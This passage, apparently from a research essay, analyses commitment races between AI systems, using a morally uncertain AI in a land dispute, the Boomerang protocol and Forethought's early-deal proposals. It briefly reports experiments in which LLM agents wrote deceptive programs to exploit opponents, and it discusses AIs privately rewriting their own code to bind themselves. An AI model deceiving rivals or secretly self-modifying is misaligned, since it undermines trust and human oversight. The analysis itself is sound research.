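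A morally uncertain AI has a similar weakness, because a rival that learns of its 60/40 split between moral views knows which arguments might make it give way. The AI could reveal its ethical reasoning only to rivals whose programs do not let that information affect their demands. The rival's program would have to guarantee this in a way the AI could check, and the AI would have to trust that no other part of the rival was learning from the disclosure.

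### Language models that write and read programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could understand such programs. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models to predict from the code whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

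Cooperation can survive occasional misreading. Suppose each program correctly judges whether the other follows the conditional rule with probability a, and cooperates only if it thinks so. With the payoffs above, two programs that follow the rule average 1 + 3a − a² each, while a program that always betrays averages 5 − 4a against a program that follows the rule. Following the rule does better if a is above about 63%. At 88%, it averages 2.9, compared with 1.5 for always betraying. But Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured accuracy on programs that nobody had written to fool the model, and a rival in a dispute would have a reason to write a deceptive one.

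They also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. Over ten rounds, each agent revised its program after seeing its opponent's last one. Some agents only maximised their payoff, some did so without deceiving anyone, and others could deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not do much better than those opponents. Programs read the opponent's code most in the first round. After that, the agents mostly adapted to how the opponent had played.

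Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which successful types of agent spread, to see which would last. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a grid game about collecting coins, the pure payoff maximisers took over.

The agents could rewrite their programs every round, so no commitment had to last, and no agent had a reason to commit before the others did. The experiments are better evidence that models can use conditional commitments than that they would avoid a race to make them.

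### Making the use of land depend on reflection

The AI in the land dispute could commit to a share of the land and decide how to use it based on what it concludes after a year of reflection. A short program would hold the claim, and the part of the AI that reflects could not change it. The rival would have to verify different things depending on what it cares about.

| What the rival cares about | What it has to verify |
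|---|---|
| Its own share | That no conclusion can increase the AI's claim |
| Preventing certain uses of the land | That the program blocks those uses whatever the AI concludes |
| The ethical theory the AI ends up with | The result of the reflection itself |

A rival that cares only about its share can check a short program without understanding the AI's ethics. A commitment to block certain uses is harder to verify, because the program has to recognise those uses. A rule against cages, for example, might miss a fenced enclosure that does the same harm. A rival that cares about the AI's final moral theory cannot verify it until the AI finishes reflecting, unless the rival has enough computing power to run the reflection itself.

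*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) builds safe Pareto improvements from commitments that others can verify only afterwards. The AI could similarly publish a record of its reflection later and accept a penalty if it had not followed the procedure, but the rival might still dislike the conclusion the AI reached.

Blocking some uses would make the commitment less valuable to the AI, but often not by much. In the model with 60% confidence in theory A and reflection that is right 90% of the time, claiming 0.6 of the land and leaving its use open was worth 0.54, while fixing everything was worth 0.36. If the rival insists on limits that leave theory B only 80% of its value, the AI expects 0.6 × (0.54 + 0.8 × 0.36), or about 0.50. Accepting the limits is better than fixing everything as long as they leave theory B more than a sixth of its value.

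Conditional commitments might also reduce the pressure to build successors with distorted goals. In the example of the two firms, an owner could write a contract requiring his manager to pursue profit if the other owner has signed the same contract, and to pursue sales otherwise. The other owner would then earn 100 by signing and at most 72 by refusing. Two AIs could likewise agree not to build successors more certain about ethics than they are, if each could inspect the other's successor.

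An agent can still gain by being first to claim a share, since waiting is worth only 0.36 in the model. Two AIs could avoid the race if each adopted the rule "I claim half and leave its use open if you do the same, and otherwise I claim 0.6". Each would expect 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and one that refused would be left with 0.4 of the land, worth 0.36. But if one AI has already bound itself to take 0.6 whatever happens, the other can only accept 0.4 or fight. The rule works if both AIs can adopt it before either makes an unconditional claim.

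Making clashes less harmful can make early claims more attractive. When a clash left the AI with nothing, claiming early was better than waiting only if the chance of a clash was below one third. If a clash instead leaves each side with 0.2 of the land, that threshold rises to one half. DiGiovanni also notes that the existing results may not hold when one side commits first. A party that was slow to adopt a safe Pareto improvement might then lose the chance to use one, so agents could feel pressure to rush even their choice of a method for making conflict less harmful.

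Conditional commitments help least when the parties are bargaining over a successor's values. In DiGiovanni's example of the doomsday device, renegotiation would replace the device with a contest in which each side tries to take over. Both might survive, and the side demanding half would not have to name its values to get a deal. But if that side lost the contest, the successor might have none of its values, whatever that side would have concluded by reflecting.

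## Agreements to delay, and the case for early deals

The simplest way for two sides bargaining over values to protect their reflection is to agree that neither will commit to anything until both have finished thinking. Both gain if they keep the agreement, but each gains more by breaking it just before the other does.

### Why promises to wait unravel

*The Commitment Races problem* compares a commitment race to the centipede game, which shows how a promise to delay commitment fails. In a common version of the game, the pot doubles each time a player passes instead of taking the larger share.

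| How the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player takes on turn 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Second player takes on turn 2 | 2 | 8 |
| First player takes on turn 3 | 16 | 4 |
| Second player takes on turn 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Nobody takes | 64 | 16 |

On turn 4, the second player prefers taking 32 to passing and getting 16. The first player foresees this, so on turn 3 he prefers taking 16 to passing and getting 8. By the same reasoning, the second player would take on turn 2, so the first player takes on turn 1. They end up with 5 units between them when they could have had 80.

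The two AIs in the land dispute could fall into the same pattern. Suppose they promise to reflect for a year and then split the land equally. Over the year, each AI's chance of putting its land to the right use rises steadily from 60% to 90%. An AI that breaks the promise gets 60% of the land but must immediately commit to a use for it, while the other finishes reflecting and then uses the remaining 40%.

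| What happens | Share of the land | Chance of the right use | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the promise | 0.5 | 90% | 0.45 |
| The AI breaks it after 11 months | 0.6 | 87.5% | 0.53 |
| The AI breaks it after 6 months | 0.6 | 75% | 0.45 |
| The AI breaks it after 1 month | 0.6 | 62.5% | 0.38 |
| The rival breaks it first | 0.4 | 90% | 0.36 |

Near the end of the year, the AI gains by breaking the promise even if it fully trusts its rival. If it expects the rival to break it after eleven months, it should break it after ten, and the rival should then break it after nine. The same reasoning applies to earlier and earlier dates, almost back to the first day, when breaking the promise is worth 0.36, no more than letting the rival go first. An AI that starts out evenly split between two theories would wait slightly longer. If its chance of the right use rises from 50% to 90%,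 it has no reason to break the promise in the first three months.

An AI can gain at most 0.09 by breaking the promise at the last moment, so a larger penalty would remove the temptation. But nobody can impose one on the two AIs, and either AI may fail to notice a breach by the other, because an AI can rewrite its code in private and show its rival the result later.

### The Boomerang protocol

An agreement could instead let agents commit whenever they like but delay when their commitments bind. *Boomerang*, a protocol posted online by July 2023, works this way. In the game of Chicken, it is as if a driver throws his steering wheel out of the window, but it comes back and he has one last chance to catch it.

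The agents make their commitments on a shared record, which could be a blockchain such as Ethereum or a powerful international body. The protocol then has four steps:

1. An agent publishes a commitment, and the record fixes the time of publication. The commitment stays tentative for a set period, which nobody can shorten.
2. Before the period ends, the agent decides whether to confirm or withdraw, and sends the record a hash of its decision. A hash is a short code that anyone can check against the original text but cannot feasibly turn back into it. The agent adds some random text first, so that a rival cannot find the decision by hashing every likely answer.
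3. After the period ends, the agent reveals its decision. If the decision does not match the hash, the record rejects the commitment.
4. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's, but only if the other's tentative period ended before its own.

One example is a game of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, he loses 20 because he ruins his car's paint, and the other gains 10. One second after the start, Alice publishes a commitment to hold firm. A second later, Bob publishes the same commitment without having seen hers. In ordinary Chicken they would now crash, but here they have a minute to reconsider, and both know that Alice was first. Alice confirms her commitment. Bob has decided to withdraw his if she confirms, so he swerves.

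Bob could decide to hold firm whatever Alice does, hoping to scare her off. But he can't show her his decision before hers is final, so it cannot influence her. If she has withdrawn, he gains 10 either way. If she has confirmed, he loses 20 with the conditional decision and 100 with the unconditional one. Alice can work this out, but she might still worry that Bob is reckless. She still does better by confirming if she thinks the chance that he will hold firm regardless is below about 27%.

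Much of the protocol's detail is meant to prevent a new race at the end of the tentative period. If agents could end the period early, each would hurry to do so, and if they could reveal their decisions early, each would hurry to announce that it would not back down. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a decision before the period ends cancel the commitment, so if Alice told Bob her decision early, he could use it to cancel. An agent might also send its hash immediately to hint that it would not withdraw, so the author suggests accepting hashes only after part of the period has passed.

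The author considered a simpler method, in which the record issues a random number at the end of the period and every decision has to include it, so nobody could decide in advance. But once Bob had his number, he might rush to commit to holding firm, hoping the news would reach Alice before she decided. To stop him, the record would have to delay his number until she had decided. On a busy network, where any two agents might clash, it would have to delay every commitment.

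There is still a single race at the very beginning to publish first. The author accepts this, and adds a rule to improve on the hasty outcome it produces. Suppose Bob realises that both could stop their cars, after which he would publicly declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1. He would lose 1 instead of 20, and she would gain 11 instead of 10. Alice has to give up her position first, so she wants a guarantee that Bob will follow through. The extra rule lets Bob publish his offer as a new commitment and allow Alice's earlier decision to depend on it. She may refuse, because being unable to respond to Bob is what makes her own commitment firm. This brings back some haggling, since Alice could turn down offers until almost no time was left, so the author would set a deadline for the last offer.

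A morally uncertain AI could use a long tentative period for reflection. If the period lasted a year, the AI could claim land for the use that Kagan's view recommends, spend the year thinking, and withdraw if it came to favour Singer's view. But a replacement commitment would start a new tentative period, and the AI would lose its place to its rival. It would do better to publish a claim to a share and leave the use open. If it had to name a use, it could change that use without losing its place only by bargaining with the rival.

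### Races the protocol leaves alone

Boomerang is meant to avoid some commitment races. Its hardest requirement, according to its author, is that commitments on the shared record be easier to make, take fewer resources or be more credible than any others. Members can easily check when an agent published something and whether its decision matches its hash, but it is much harder to check that no agent has bound itself elsewhere, for instance by editing its own code. Members could punish those who do, but punishing leaves the punisher worse off, so each would prefer to leave it to the others.

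Reputation is another weakness. An agent might deliberately hold firm against earlier claimants so that future rivals expect it to do the same to them. In the Chicken example, Bob's rivals should withdraw, even when they were first, if they think the chance of this is above 27%. The record could hide everyone's identity, but agents would then also lose the benefit of good reputations. If it erased only the identities of ruthless agents, every newcomer would look suspicious. An agent could also announce its decision publicly and pay a reliable go-between to hash it and keep the random text secret. The announcement would be believable even though nobody could prove what the hash contained.

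A critic objected that people improvise real commitments, for example by making a public announcement or leaving their money at home. Alice would rather bind herself immediately this way, the critic argued, because a commitment she can revoke is only a statement of intent. A defender of the protocol replied that Alice loses nothing by using it, because Bob knows that her decision will become final before his. The defender added that being able to withdraw helps Bob, who committed only because he learned of Alice's commitment late. The author granted that it might be too easy to commit outside the protocol, and that making the protocol the main way to commit "would require a crazy amount of cooperation".

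The defender's reply makes an exception for cases where Bob is verifiably updateless and Alice is not, because he would hold firm whatever he learned about her. The protocol also orders commitments by clock time, whereas in Kokotajlo's account the order depends on what each agent has learned about the other. Agents that bargain only by predicting each other have no shared record.

### Reflecting without modelling rivals

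Kokotajlo has suggested a precaution that an agent can take alone. Learning of a rival's commitment can weaken an agent's position, so the agent could keep thinking but avoid considering what hostile agents are likely to commit to. It would first study bargaining in general and adopt a bargaining method with good properties, and only then consider particular rivals. Human designers could likewise leave the choice of method to more capable systems.

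Macé and colleagues try to make further thought safe whatever it uncovers, whereas Kokotajlo accepts that some thoughts are dangerous and would postpone them. Postponing them offers limited protection because, as with the driver's blindfold, a rival can still study the agent while the agent refuses to study the rival. If the rival has already bound itself to take 60% of the land, the agent will eventually find out and have to give way or fight. But the agent can first choose a considered way of responding, without knowing which response would suit that rival. Kokotajlo thought things might mostly work out if the agents in a race were clever enough to take this step before learning much about each other. Staying ignorant for too long would bring a different danger. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* lists more frequent coordination failures among the likely drawbacks of not updating,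 and refusing to learn about rivals could have a similar effect.

The AI could continue much of its moral reflection under this restriction. It could spend the whole year studying whether a canary counts for as much as a giraffe, since the answer depends on what their lives are like and how to compare them, not on a rival's bargaining strategy. It could also reconsider whether to maximise expected choiceworthiness or act on its most credible theory.

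Fairness is harder to study without thinking about other agents. An agent can compare the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions in the abstract, but to judge whether a principle of fairness is good, it may need to know who else would accept it. Some ethical theories even define right conduct by what others could reasonably agree to. An AI that took such a theory seriously would have to think about those others, including hostile ones.

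Ordinary study could also breach the restriction by accident. The history that Kokotajlo recommends studying is full of threats, and an AI that tests its ethical views by imagining a clever opponent is already modelling another mind. Since the agent has to settle how it will bargain before it looks at its rivals, it must settle its views on fairness first, with the least evidence about how they work in practice. The precaution therefore protects reflection about animals better than reflection about what bargainers owe each other.

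### Gains that depend on uncertainty

Agreements to delay assume that it is better to decide later. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues the opposite for some agreements. It considers deals made before an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in progress driven by AI that can do AI research. It compares some of these to house insurance, which an owner and an insurer can agree on only while neither knows whether lightning will strike.

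In its main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would let one of them take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1 unit. Each values resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to it. On this scale, 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each power should therefore prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to the gamble, and an even split would give it 5,000.

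The table shows how the surplus from a deal shrinks as one side's advantage grows. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side receives the least it would accept.

| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

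Both sides would accept an even split until one has about a 92% chance of winning. Forethought argues that they should still make a deal as early as possible, because although news might bring the odds closer to even, on average it reduces the surplus. Suppose the US has an 80% chance, which leaves a surplus of 8,409, and next year's news will move this to 70% or 90% with equal probability. The surplus will then be 9,353 or 6,016, an average of about 7,685. If the stronger side is tempted to hold out for better terms, the weaker side can offer it a larger share now, and both will be better off than if they had waited.

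The argument depends heavily on logarithmic utility. A power that valued every unit equally would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and narrowly refuse an even split. The AI in the land dispute is more like that power, since on both Kagan's view and Singer's, twice as much land supporting twice as many animals is twice as good. It would still have a reason to make a deal, because a fight would damage both systems, which is not the case in Forethought's example.

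An early deal also differs from the commitments in a race because both sides bind themselves to the same terms. If the AIs agreed on day one to split the land equally and leave its use open, each could reflect for the full year and expect 0.45, the same as if both had kept the promise to wait. Neither would gain land by moving first if someone could enforce the split. *Boomerang* similarly argues for adopting its protocol early, because agents will accept it more readily before they know which of them will be strong.

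### Deals that turn on moral inquiry

Forethought also describes trades that depend on what people eventually conclude about ethics. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a totalist theory will turn out to be correct, and that resources would then do 100 times as much good. Ben agrees about the odds but values resources equally in both cases. Each starts with 50 units. Ben agrees to give Ava all of his units if totalism turns out to be correct, in exchange for 6 of hers if it does not.

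| | If totalism is correct (10%) | If it is not (90%) | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ava without the deal | 50 | 50 | 545 |
| Ava with the deal | 100 | 44 | 1,040 |
| Ben without the deal | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ben with the deal | 0 | 56 | 50.4 |

Ava nearly doubles the good she expects to do, and Ben gains slightly. She can't do much better trading with Ben alone, because he has only 50 units to sell. In a large market of people who didn't share her concerns, she could put everything she had into the 10% case and multiply her impact by up to about ten. Others who share her moral aims would also benefit without taking part.

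Ava and Ben's deal needs someone to decide whether totalism has turned out to be correct. They might trust a wise friend, but Forethought thinks an AI arbiter could make such deals more practical. Ava and Ben would agree in advance on a developer, the wording of the question, the date for asking it, and tests of whether the model reasons fairly. The model could rule for either of them or cancel the deal. Progress in philosophy might also speed up enough to answer old questions within a few years.

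A deal like this lets Ava commit early without deciding whether totalism is true, because the terms depend on the result of the inquiry. But Ava and Ben must decide now what will count as a result, and Forethought concedes that they would have to negotiate which model to use and what to ask it. If Ava later concluded that the model reasoned badly about ethics, she would still owe Ben his 6 units. She would have fixed a standard for moral progress, much like an AI that defines its wiser self too early. Ben would also have a reason to look for a question that the model was likely to answer his way.

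### Keeping an early deal

Any of these deals could fail if, once the uncertainty ends, one side no longer wants to keep its side of the deal. No higher authority holds states to their agreements, and if breaking a deal would give a state a decisive advantage, sanctions and a damaged reputation would hardly deter it. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short version of the paper, objected that powerful parties have often broken their earlier deals.

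One remedy Forethought considers is for the two powers to grow in step, each retaliating against small breaches. This could work as long as they could observe each other's strength, no single breach was decisive, and both cared enough about the future. The treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals relied on satellites and inspections to monitor each side's forces. But a state might be able to secretly develop the technology for a decisive advantage.

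Each power could also hand decisions to AI systems that would punish a breach by the other side, or damage their own side if it broke the terms. The other side would then have to verify that these systems did what their owner claimed. But a state that can build an AI to enforce a treaty can also build one to enforce a demand. Another option is a joint enforcement body run by AI systems that both powers had helped to design. Forethought is fairly unsure whether any of this would work, though more hopeful than not. *Law-Following AI 3* considers deals in which leading nations stop racing and share the economic benefits, and argues that lawless AI agents would undermine them.

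Individuals have courts, but most of the wealth at stake might not exist yet, so nobody can put it aside as security. According to Forethought, common-law courts would probably not enforce a promise to hand over a future windfall. Deals would be easiest if governments auctioned new resources, such as rights to sunlight in space, because people could then stake money they already have.

### Protecting people from unwise deals

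Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. It distinguishes this from bad luck, such as insuring a house that never burns down. Someone who sells a claim to vast future resources because she can't imagine what she would do with them may later see that her reasoning was poor from the start. Societies stop children from signing long contracts for this reason. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for shares in the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation, sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

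A moral mistake could be just as costly. If an AI stakes its land on a theory that it later finds confused, it may have no way to earn the land back. Forethought proposes several safeguards:

- **Caps.** Nobody could stake more than, say, 10% of an eventual claim on future resources.
- **Tests of understanding.** Only parties who could show that they grasped the terms and the stakes could make a deal.
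- **Voiding.** A judge, or an AI model that the parties had agreed on, could cancel a deal if one side had seriously misjudged it given what was knowable at the time.
- **Staged renegotiation.** A first deal could cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with a promise to negotiate again near the end.

Caps are most useful to an agent that worries about fixing its values. Suppose the AI with 60% confidence in one theory claims 0.6 of the land, binds a tenth of its claim to that theory, and decides how to use the rest after reflecting. Its expected value is about 0.52, compared with 0.54 if it leaves the whole claim open and 0.36 if it binds all of it.

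A voiding clause is like a revisable commitment, except that an outsider decides when to revise it. The other side can rely on it more, since a party can't cancel whenever it changes its mind. But whoever is losing under the deal will want to call it a mistake, and the judge has to distinguish mistakes from regret. The parties would also be trusting a model that may not exist yet to make that judgment.

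The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is a precedent for renegotiation, since it provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know what Antarctic resources would be worth. *How to make the future better* similarly recommends that major new institutions expire unless renewed. It cites the interim agreements that initially governed Intelsat, the US-led project behind the first global communications satellite network. But an expiry date can restart the race. If the odds had moved to 90–10 by then, the weaker power in Forethought's example would accept as few as 3 units. Both sides could foresee this and compete to be stronger when the deal ended, and the first agreement might collapse before then.

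Forethought admits that none of the safeguards is foolproof and that they would also block some good deals. It leans towards gradually allowing the most promising kinds of deal, and is confident that permitting some deals, with suitable safeguards, is much better than permitting none. That seems reasonable for individuals, since courts and regulators could apply the rules. Two AI systems with no authority above them would have only the safeguards they wrote into their own agreement.

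### Dividing resources and fixing their use

Forethought also suggests that society could limit early deals to ownership and exclude plans for how owners will use what they get. A morally uncertain agent could then fix only its share.

| Deal | What it fixes | What reflection can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Two powers split future resources | Each side's share | How each side uses its share |
| Ava and Ben trade on totalism | Their shares under each verdict, and who gives the verdict | How each uses what it ends up with |
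| Two AIs agree never to cage canaries | One use of the land | Every other use |
| Two powers build one AI with agreed values | The use of everything that AI controls | Whatever the agreed values leave open |

The deal in the last row resembles a suggestion from a commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, who thought the most valuable early agreement would be for the US and China to build a joint "consensus" superintelligence aligned to "the good". This would remove the contest over shares, because neither side would have its own. But the two powers would have to say what "the good" meant, or how the AI should find out, and their answer would govern everything the AI did. If they made a mistake in a deal over shares instead, each side could still change its mind about its own part.

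Agreements about use can still be worthwhile. Forethought would consider restrictions on building weapons or causing what others see as grave wrongs, and a narrow ban of this kind leaves most moral questions open. The AI in the land dispute could accept a ban on cages if every theory it took seriously condemned them. If only Singer's view condemned them, the ban would fix part of the AI's ethics based on a view it holds with 40% confidence, and that confidence might fall.

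Ownership deals are impossible if nobody can own the resources. Forethought considers a future in which a public body or collective process manages them for everyone. People could then trade only influence, for example by supporting each other's proposals as legislators do. An AI that traded its vote on cages for a rival's vote on giraffes would have to know what it thought about both. If the AI asked the rival to support whatever the AI later concluded, the rival would have the same reason to refuse as in bargaining over a successor's values.
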